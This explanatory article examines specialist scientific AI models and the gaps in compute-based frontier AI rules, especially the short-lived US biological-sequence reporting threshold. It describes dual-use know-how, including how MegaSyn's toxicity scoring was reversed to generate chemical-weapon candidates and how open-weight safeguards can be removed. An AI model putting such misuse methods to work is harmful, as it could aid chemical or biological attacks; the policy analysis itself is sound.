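# Specialist scientific AI models and the limits of frontier AI regulation

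## What specialist models are, and how AI laws decide which models to cover

A specialist model is an AI model built or tuned for one technical domain, such as protein design, chemistry or finding flaws in software. Most are research tools made by universities and companies, often on modest budgets, and many developers publish them for anyone to download. When governments began writing laws on advanced AI in 2023, they had in mind the very large general systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Those laws mostly decide which models to cover by the amount of computing used in training, how general the model is, or the size of the company behind it. A small model for one science can fall outside all three tests and still have capabilities that worry officials responsible for biological, chemical or computer security. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about how much this gap matters and how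 much closing it would hinder research.

### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A structure-prediction model takes that string and predicts the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into, which helps biologists work out what the protein does. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind. In chemistry, a drug-discovery model can take the properties a medicine should have and propose chemical structures that may have them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) lists both structure prediction and drug discovery among the ordinary scientific uses of AI. A cybersecurity model takes a program's source code and finds mistakes that might let an intruder in, sometimes proposing a repair. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal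 Register, 2023) told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to try this kind of AI on the government's own software.

A chatbot, by contrast, runs on a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of human writing and can attempt almost any task that people do in words. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), testimony to the US Congress, the physician Jassi Pannu distinguishes biological AI models, which learn from biological sequences, structures, functions or images, from language models, which learn from text and pictures that people made. A structure-prediction model cannot hold a conversation about the protein whose shape it predicts. Its users are usually scientists who already know what to ask and how to check the answer. That answer is only a prediction, and the Congressional Research Service points out that someone has to physically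 make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it is useful.

The line between specialist and general models is not sharp. Some biological models do one job, as AlphaFold 2 does, while others, such as the protein model ESM3, learn from a large number of sequences and serve many purposes within biology. A specialist model can also begin as a language model. Computer code is a kind of text, so developers often make a cybersecurity specialist by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on new data. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, expected that language models fine-tuned on biological data might one day become the most powerful biological design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023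 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

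For most language models, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, also called weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the small pieces that developers split the data into. A token is a word or part of one in a language model, and may be a single amino acid in a protein model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter to improve the next prediction takes about four more.

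Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 2.4 times below 10^23, 240 times below 10^25 and 2,400 times below 10^26, the three thresholds in existing rules. About 220 A100s could do this much computation in a week at top speed, though real training runs reach perhaps half that speed. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. Training this model would then cost around $30,000 before salaries and failed experiments, an amount a university department could afford.

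A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much data. The formula suits dense transformers, the standard design for large language models, but many scientific models have a different design. Their developers can instead calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The Commission accepts either method, provided that the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent.

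### The tests for coverage

Lawmakers have so far used four kinds of test to decide which AI models a law covers. A compute test sets a threshold in FLOP, known as a compute threshold. A generality test covers only models that can do many different things, so it excludes a model that only plays chess, however much compute went into it. The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models is based mainly on this test. A size test is based on the size of the developer, usually measured by annual revenue. A release test is based on how the model reaches its users. For example, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act exempts general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation requirements, unless they are powerful enough to count as carrying systemic risk.

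Lawmakers often require a model to meet several of these tests, so failing any one of them excludes it. California's SB 53 of 2025 applies only to a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarizes a foundation model as one with broad training data, a design aimed at general output and the capacity to adapt to many tasks. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms for the law as enacted.

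Compute became the most prominent of the four largely because it is convenient. Regulators can use it before a model is released, since developers have to budget for compute before training begins. Testing what a model can do requires a finished model, expert testers and some agreement on what the results mean. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out the computers can verify the figure without seeing the model's design or data, and that a developer cannot cut compute to avoid the law without ending up with a weaker model. A high threshold also keeps students and start-ups outside the law, because compute is expensive.

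For language models, training compute was a useful indicator of ability. Researchers had found that as training compute rises, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls along a fairly smooth curve, a regularity called a scaling law. Models with lower error also tend to do better at practical tasks. *Recital 111* in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's site, cautiously describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding other indicators.

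Training compute is a rough proxy for risk even for language models, because compute is only loosely related to prediction error, prediction error to ability, and ability to risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that some 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26, the threshold in a US export-control rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more developers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a model below the threshold may catch up with those above it if its users use far more compute on each answer. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and defend it only as a first filter, followed by proper capability tests for the models it catches.

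That defence is reasonable for general models, where a false alarm leads to some reporting and testing. It is much weaker for specialist models, because a small model that the first filter misses never gets the later tests. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology. Biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, their abilities depend much more on data quality, and there is little research on their scaling laws. A threshold low enough to cover them might also cover a great many laboratories.

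### More attackers, or worse attacks

People who work on biological security distinguish two risks from AI. It could enable more people to do serious harm, or it could increase the worst harm anyone can do. Sandbrink made this distinction in 2023, associating language models mainly with the first risk and biological design tools mainly with the second.

A language model can explain a difficult subject to a beginner, answer follow-up questions and help when an experiment goes wrong. If its safeguards fail, someone without training might get further with a known danger than they would have alone. Specialists call this help "uplift", and it means that more people can reach the same danger. A biological design tool is of little use to a beginner, who would not know what to ask it or how to turn the answer into anything real. But it might give a skilled team something they could not learn from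 reading, such as the design of a biological agent more harmful than any found in nature. The possible damage then grows, while the number of people able to cause it stays about the same. Pannu also uses "uplift" to mean that more people can carry out an attack, and associates biological AI models with "raising the ceiling of harm".

This is why most discussion of biological AI models concerns the ceiling. It also helps explain why tests built around big companies fit these models badly. Much of the worry about chatbots comes from how many people use them, and revenue is at least a rough guide to that. But a tool can be dangerous in the hands of a few experts even if it has few customers and earns little revenue.

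The sorting was meant to be provisional. Sandbrink noted that design tools could also lower barriers if their designs began to work the first time, without laboratory testing, and that the two technologies together could put greater harm within reach of more people. By December 2025, Pannu was reporting that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps) and AI-written code were making biological models more accessible to non-experts. It is much less clear how close the ceiling of harm is to rising. Sandbrink called the risks still largely speculative, and Pannu, who wants more oversight, told Congress that current biological models have significant performance limitations. Those are reasons to find out what a given model can do, and a law's coverage test determines whether that happens.

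### Open weights

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the learned parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. A developer can instead keep the parameters on its own computers and let users send requests. It can then refuse a request, close an account, fix a faulty safeguard for all users at once or withdraw the model.

A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up all of this, because each download is a complete working copy. The developer can delete the original file but cannot reach the copies on other people's machines, see what their owners do with them, or make anyone install a safer version. As Sandbrink observes, users who have the weights can also remove the safeguards inside the model and pass the altered model on. If a dangerous ability is discovered a year after release, a law can punish the developer or forbid further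 distribution, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

Scientists have good reasons to publish anyway. Open release makes it easiest for others to build on a model, and it sometimes helps outsiders understand the risks. It is also common in biology. Sandbrink found that design tools are frequently open, whether they come from academia, like RFDiffusion, or from industry, like ProGen2. Safeguards for such models are only certain to work if they are applied before publication, so it matters a great deal whether any rule covers the models by then. Governments have so far set compute thresholds at three levels.

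| Training compute | Instrument | Models above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines (2025) | Models that generate language, or images or video from text, as an indication that they are general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (2024), Article 51 | General-purpose AI models presumed to carry systemic risk |
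| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Models of any kind |
| 10^26 FLOP | US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Advanced models under export control |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models |

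## 2022 to autumn 2023: the first warnings about small scientific models

### A drug-discovery model with its scoring reversed

An early and widely reported warning came from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for medicines for rare diseases. In 2020 it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how such software might do harm. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never thought about the question and decided to test it. They published the result with two co-authors in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

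The company's software, MegaSyn, generates new molecules. Other models predict how each molecule would behave in the body, and MegaSyn uses their scores to generate more of the kinds that score well. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on the intended target and loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina and Ekins changed the scoring so that molecules gained points for predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours they had about 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical warfare agents, although the training data had not included them, and many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

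The equipment was ordinary. The journal article mentions an in-house server, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work used a 2015 Mac, open-source data and a bit of programming. If the Mac performed a trillion operations per second, the whole run took about 2 × 10^16 operations. The lowest compute threshold any government has since adopted, 10^23 operations, is about five million times higher, and it counts only the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it.

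The team worked only on a computer and did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether a chemist could make them. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions were bound to be false positives. A 2026 review of cancer-drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not how toxic the particular molecules were.

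Even so, the authors and the journal treated the work as sensitive. In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission, that the authors cut some details, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. Ekins briefed the White House in March 2022 and in June spoke to the Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The FBI also telephoned. Ekins ends the slides by asking whether the work should have been published at all.

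### The objection that making the molecule is harder

Few critics doubted the result. Von Csefalvay (2022) wrote in *A different shade of grey* that anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew such a model could run in reverse. Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that he was more surprised by the drug-discovery community's shock than by the finding.

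They disagreed about its implications. Von Csefalvay thought a list of structures did not bring anyone much closer to a weapon. He argued that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make, that a weapon needs many properties besides toxicity, and that existing agents are lethal enough that nobody needs new ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. Urbina himself called synthesis "another barrier" in an interview with The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Suggests 40,000 New Possible Chemical Weapons In Just Six Hours*.

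Chemists went into more detail at a June 2022 workshop at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023), Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told participants the concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". Software for planning how to make a molecule worked well for ordinary medicine-like compounds but had trouble with some smaller ones, including nerve agents. Even a good plan left the chemist with many decisions to make in the lab.

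These are strong arguments against treating the 40,000 molecules as 40,000 weapons, but weaker arguments for ignoring the software. Drug companies also face the difficulty of synthesis, and they still find design models worth paying for. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons effort. Synthesis could also become easier than it was in 2022. By August 2025, Jogalekar (2025) was arguing in *The Sarin shortcut* that AI tools could make the synthesis and malicious use of nerve agents slightly more likely, and that the difference mattered.

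Von Csefalvay and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both resisted regulation on this evidence. Von Csefalvay expected it to hinder research without stopping a determined adversary. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors had suggested vetting users and keeping such models on the developer's own servers. In March 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* built on the server idea, proposing that the server refuse to return any compound above a set level of predicted toxicity. It argued that the possible harm was severe and that intervening once someone was already planning an attack worked poorly. A month later, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* described how developers could add noise to the most sensitive entries in the training data so that a model learned less from them.

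### Sandbrink's two policy problems

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, began his June 2023 article with the molecule generator and then turned to biology, where an agent that spreads from person to person could do far more damage than a chemical. The article introduced the term "biological design tools", which gave officials a name for models that extend what experts can do and distinguished them from chatbots, which give more people access to existing knowledge.

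Assessing the danger of each kind of model takes different evidence. To learn whether a language model helps novices, researchers can give it to some people, give others only the internet, and compare the two groups. Sandbrink describes an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemic agents and came away with relevant information. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Testing novices would reveal little about a design tool, whose likely users are already experts. Researchers would need laboratory experiments to find out whether the tool's designs work and whether they go beyond what nature or older methods offer, and some of those experiments are ones nobody should do.

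The two kinds of model also had different developers. A few companies had trained the large language models at great expense, so a government knew whom to ask for safety tests before release. Universities as well as companies made design tools, and often released the weights openly. Sandbrink wanted independent testing before release and a discussion of whether the most powerful tools should require users to identify themselves. His firmest recommendation was mandatory synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check what customers order. Screening applies to the risks from both kinds of model, because building a biological design requires DNA whichever kind helped. He added that screeners would have to improve their methods as design tools advanced.

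In 2023, the division between chatbots and biological AI models meant that a government could deal with chatbots without addressing biological models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, published in June 2026, still treats biological AI models as a separate class.

### What the frontier proposals assumed

A month after Sandbrink's article, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a plan for regulating the most advanced AI. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and enforcement that might extend to licences.

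Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three features of general models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly through publication, copying or theft. The first feature matters less for a specialist model, whose developer usually knows what it is for. They therefore left narrow models out of their definition, even those with dangerous capabilities, and gave models that optimise for toxicity as an example. They reasoned that harm from such a model would be intended or at least foreseen, so existing law could deal with whoever built it. They called for the law to be amended urgently where it fell short.

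That reasoning suits a person who sets out to build a generator of poisons, but it fits the North Carolina case poorly. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had built MegaSyn to find medicines, and turning it to the opposite purpose took hours. Someone else with similar software could do the same without its developer intending or foreseeing it. Elsewhere in the paper, Anderljung and colleagues cite the same experiment as a sign that dangerous chemical and biological capabilities were starting to emerge.

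They also assumed that dangerous models would be expensive to train. As one option, they suggested regulating foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which they expected to cost close to $100 million or more in computing, and exempting all developers below that threshold. This was meant to spare small and academic developers, "whose models will likely contribute very little to overall risk". They acknowledged that if millions of people could afford to make frontier models, rather than a handful, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

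Well over a handful of developers could already build capable protein models. Anderljung and colleagues' examples of how fast AI spreads include AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2020. Two years later, a diverse group of researchers had built and openly released OpenFold, a model of similar ability. The paper presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies, so leaving out narrow models was a choice about scope, but it left others to write the targeted rules for those models.

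### Four difficulties with regulating biological tools

In November 2023, *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) addressed that task more directly. It argued that policies designed for large language models would work poorly in biology, for four reasons. The paper listed 25 possible measures and favoured seven, but did not match them to the four problems it had identified. The seven can nonetheless be sorted by the problem they address.

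Nobody had agreed which capabilities were acceptable. A model that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen, but burdening harmless tools would slow medical research without improving safety. US policy on risky laboratory work already had a list of "experiments of concern", though the policy was contested and under revision. Moulange and colleagues used it as their example and wanted an equally precise definition of a biological design tool of concern, along with standard tests for dangerous capabilities. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) later took up the task of defining such capabilities in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

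Limits on computing power would also miss most of these models. RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts protein structures, has 130 million parameters and trained for four weeks on eight V100 chips. Moulange and colleagues estimated that the training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and would cost about $10,000 at September 2023 cloud prices. GPT-4, then the most capable language model, had reportedly cost about $63 million to train, some 6,000 times as much. RoseTTAFold's training compute was about 270 times below the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the White House had just set for biological models. Moulange and colleagues round this gap up to three orders of magnitude.

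They therefore favoured controls at the point where a design becomes a physical object, such as synthesis screening and better security for laboratory equipment, including benchtop machines that make DNA. RoseTTAFold was small, but the models that mattered most might not stay small, because a well-funded developer could always train a larger one.

The third difficulty was that the developers were scattered and often had no commercial motive. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments that summer from seven AI companies, few enough to consult and keep track of. Biological tools came from academic laboratories and start-ups in many countries, so a regulator would have to spend more to find them all, and strict rules in one country might favour developers in another. Small laboratories also lacked the money and expertise for serious cybersecurity. Moulange and colleagues suggested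 developing good practice through academic conferences and existing research collaborations. They also proposed that governments pay for secure shared hosting, so that a laboratory could offer its model to others without running its own servers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* counted tools worldwide and confirms that developers were scattered in 2023, but their movement to countries with weaker rules was a prediction.

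Finally, safeguards may not survive the release of a model's weights. Moulange and colleagues valued open release because it lets other scientists reproduce and check results, but they pointed to an open image generator whose safety filter users could disable. They favoured managed access, which they called structured access, with checks on users' identities and a way for users to report dangerous behaviour to the developer. They conceded that managed access is incompatible with open weights. Publishing the weights also undermines the identity checks. In practice, their main remedy was to persuade developers of the riskiest models not to publish the weights.

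Image generators had already lost safeguards, but for biological tools this was largely a forecast, because it was unclear how many had any safeguards and Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone trying to use one to cause harm. They expected the first misuse to come from well-resourced, technically competent groups, such as those linked to state weapons programmes. These groups could train their own $10,000 model regardless of what other developers published.

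## October 2023 to January 2025: the US reporting threshold for biological-sequence models

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, only weeks before Moulange and colleagues published their paper comparing RoseTTAFold with the order's 10^23 threshold. Section 4.2 set this reporting threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the one for AI models in general. It lasted less than fifteen months, and it is unclear whether any developer of a biological model ever reported under it.

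### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Dual-use here means that a model with civilian uses could also do serious harm. Companies had to describe their training runs, including planned ones, and how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they guarded the weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous or faulty output from a model. The federal standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons.

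Commerce was also to decide which models the duty covered and to keep the criteria up to date. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with more than 10^23 if its developer had used "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the strings of letters that record DNA, RNA or proteins. The White House did not explain in section 4.2 how it chose either number. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could pay.

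Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, but this would seldom have revealed a biological training run. The requirement covered only clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to finish 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes. A biology laboratory can do the same training on a far smaller cluster by running it for longer.

The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the White House did not need a new statute. The Act lets the President demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later explained how AI fitted this purpose in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on AI models,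 so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable and secure they were, and what an adversary might do with them. Information collected under the Act is confidential unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so outside researchers were unlikely to see what companies reported.

### A definition that fitted chatbots better

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use biological weapons.

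This is a fair description of a large language model. A typical biological model is much smaller, learns from one kind of data and is useful in one field. The order's list of examples was open-ended, but none of them covered the main worry about biological models, which is that they might help experts do worse harm.

Section 4.2 nevertheless applied the reporting duty to "any model" above the interim thresholds. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* treats models above either threshold as covered, but Commerce's 2024 notice describes the reporting requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that also meet the technical conditions. On Commerce's reading, a protein model above the 10^23 threshold could still be exempt because it was too small or too narrow.

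Size would rarely have decided whether a protein model above the threshold met the order's definition. Epoch AI estimates that all known protein sequences total roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, and a model trained once on each of them needs about 12 billion parameters to reach 10^23 operations. A protein model above the threshold would therefore be close to the definition's minimum size, unless its developers repeated the data many times. Breadth is harder to judge, because the order did not settle whether billions of protein sequences count as broad data.

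It was also somewhat unclear who had to report. The duty to report clusters applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", but the duty to report models applied only to "companies". A university that trained a large biological model could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

### One model above the threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, checked early in 2024 which models the lower threshold would catch. It collected nearly a hundred biological sequence models from the research literature, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. The clearest case was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap Research had trained in 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

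C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP,

or six times the threshold.

The hardware gives a rough check on the estimate of 6 × 10^23 operations. The developers used 768 A100 chips for 163 days, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. The chips would have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations if they had run without a break at their top speed of 312 trillion operations per second each. The estimate implies they averaged about 18 per cent of that speed. That is low for a large training run, so the chips may have been idle some of the time, or the true total may be higher. Epoch AI notes that training was still going on when the developers last updated their paper. Either way, the model is well above the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations.

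More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, including Meta's ESM2-15B and the Nucleotide Transformer, which was trained on DNA. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year over the previous six years. At that rate, the successor to a model just above 10^22 would cross the threshold in about a year.

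The growth rate is less certain than the xTrimoPGLM figure. The data were too scattered to fit a single trend, so Epoch AI first dropped the models with the lowest compute in each year. It had no principled way to choose the cut-off, so it tried three, which gave rates from 8.7 to 10.4. Two of its other findings suggest that training compute could still grow. The known stock of protein sequences was nearly ten times what the largest training runs had used, and companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind regularly trained models for other purposes with ten or a hundred times more compute than their protein models.

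The order could do little about xTrimoPGLM, because its developers were in China and Commerce was collecting information from US companies. Later in 2024, Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the research organisation GovAI, identified three publicly known models that appeared to exceed 10^23: xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Galactica. Epoch AI thought Galactica was probably not covered, because most of its training data were text. Without xTrimoPGLM and Galactica, only ESM3, from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, remains. Halstead likewise thought the reporting requirement might apply to only one existing model.

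### What "primarily" left out

Galactica has 120 billion parameters and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included two large biological databases, UniProt and RefSeq, but they made up less than half of the total. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens. Even if its developer included every known protein sequence, the 1.4 trillion biological tokens would be a small minority of the training data. Epoch AI points out that such a model would not have to be reported, because its training compute would be ten times below the general threshold, yet it might match or outperform a smaller model trained only on proteins that did have to be reported.

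Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, which the youth campaign group sent to Commerce in response to the 2024 notice, makes the same point with a hypothetical example. One model's training data are 60 per cent biological, while another model trains on twice as much data, of which 40 per cent is biological. If "primarily" means more than half, only the first counts, although the second has trained on a third more biological data. Encode Justice suggested setting a threshold for either the percentage or the total quantity of biological data. It acknowledged that a percentage threshold would still miss large mixed models and could burden small, purely biological ones, while a quantity threshold would go out of date as model designs improved.

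A fixed percentage would also need a unit, and Section 4.2 did not specify whether a developer should measure the biological share in tokens, database entries or computing time. A developer who trained a model first on text and then at length on sequences could get a different percentage with each unit.

The order did not define "biological sequence data", and many biological models learn partly from protein structures. The Protein Data Bank holds about 213,000 structures that scientists determined by experiment, and other databases hold hundreds of millions more that AI predicted. A structure is a list of atomic positions rather than a sequence, although every protein structure has a corresponding sequence. A developer whose model learned mostly from structures therefore had at least an argument for not reporting it. The order did define "omics", a broader term for the molecules that make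 up a cell, and used it elsewhere when commissioning a study of sensitive data. Models that learn from small molecules, like the toxicity predictors behind MegaSyn, were clearly outside the lower threshold.

### Reporting without a duty to test

Where the threshold applied, a company had to report information to the government. Until NIST issued its guidance, the company had to report the results of any relevant red-team testing it had done, and if it had done none, it could say so. Section 4.2 did not require companies to make a model safer or to withhold a dangerous one. Halstead observes that no US regulation required developers of biological tools to assess the tools' risks, or to withhold a tool if its risks looked excessive.

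The government would have learned little about an open model from the answers to some of the questions. Companies had to explain who possessed the weights and how they protected them. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the biological models it surveyed offered their code and weights as free downloads, so for most of them the answer would have been that anyone could have a copy. A report about a planned training run was potentially more useful, because officials would have received it while they could still talk to the developer.

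Requiring tests would also have had drawbacks. Like Sandbrink, Halstead warns that a full test of a design tool could itself be dangerous. As a first step, he proposes that governments list worrying capabilities and regularly search published research for signs that existing tools have them. This is much cheaper and safer than testing, and it works for tools of any size. But it relies on what developers choose to publish, and by the time they publish, an open model is already in circulation. Halstead wants the results kept private so that the review does not point people to the most dangerous tools.

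### Does more compute mean more danger?

Halstead's more basic objection is to the threshold itself. Biological tools vary much more than chatbots in purpose and design, so, like Heim and Koessler, he is unsure whether compute predicts what the tools can do or how dangerous they are.

Training compute is some guide to ability among protein language models, but a much weaker one across different families of models. Epoch AI reports that protein language models have gained a great deal from scale, and xTrimoPGLM did better than the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. AlphaFold 2, however, was designed to predict structures, and other researchers at its developer later adapted it to predict which single changes to human proteins would disrupt their function. A regulator who knew only its training compute could not have foreseen that use. Moreover, benchmark scores measure general scientific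 skill, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

The case for the threshold is strongest if its purpose was early warning. Reporting the compute of a planned run takes very little effort and does not require anyone to handle dangerous biology. With one or two models above the threshold, the duty affected hardly anyone. If growth continued at the rate Epoch AI had measured, officials would learn about the largest new models as they appeared, and could use that time to work out which abilities mattered. The order had also commissioned some of the research needed for that work, including a Homeland Security assessment of which types of AI model posed biological and chemical risks, and a National Academies study of models trained on biological data. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, welcomed both but noted that existing rules on risky biological research did not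 adequately define what level of risk was concerning.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper arguing for mandatory oversight, also uses compute to select which models to regulate. It argues that voluntary risk assessment will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard method. But it says only a narrow set of advanced biological models warrants oversight at present, and it would start with those trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that level would have given no warning in 2024, since xTrimoPGLM was about 170 times below it. The White House's lower threshold was much more likely to cover the next generation of large protein models.

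Falling below either threshold did not show that a model was safe. Encode Justice, which supported a separate biological threshold, called compute probably the best proxy available but wanted Commerce to move away from it or modify it as soon as possible, and to revise the thresholds twice a year until then. It warned that a narrow biological model well below the threshold could be as dangerous as a general model above 10^26. The threshold was a reasonable way to identify the largest training runs, but officials would have needed another method, such as Halstead's literature reviews, to find the most dangerous ones.

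### The rule that Commerce proposed

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing this one-off survey with a permanent rule. Any US person or organisation planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would notify the bureau by email each quarter, then have 30 days to answer its questions.

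The proposed rule did not include the biological threshold. In its request for comments, the bureau wrote that models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which had the lower threshold of 10^23, "will be addressed in a separate survey". It gave no date for that survey and no reason for separating it.

One possible reason is that the bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them technology companies with ample resources, and on that basis certified that small organisations would not bear a significant burden. A threshold that cost $70,000 to reach would have made this harder to certify. The draft also resolved an ambiguity in the order by defining "company" to include universities and research centres. But without the lower threshold, this made no difference to a university with a protein model trained using 10^23 or 10^24 operations.

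The order's interim criteria applied until Commerce adopted final ones, so in principle the 10^23 threshold remained in force throughout 2024. Whether anyone reported under it is unknown. The bureau confirmed that it had collected information through the January survey, but did not name the companies or disclose whether any of them made biological models. The Act keeps such answers confidential, so the lack of published reports does not prove that none were filed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November.

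### Revocation, and what came after

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also rescinded other orders by his predecessor. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, confirms the revocation. The revocation ended both interim thresholds and the instruction on which Commerce had based its proposed rule. Commerce had not yet defined "primarily" or set a permanent threshold for biology.

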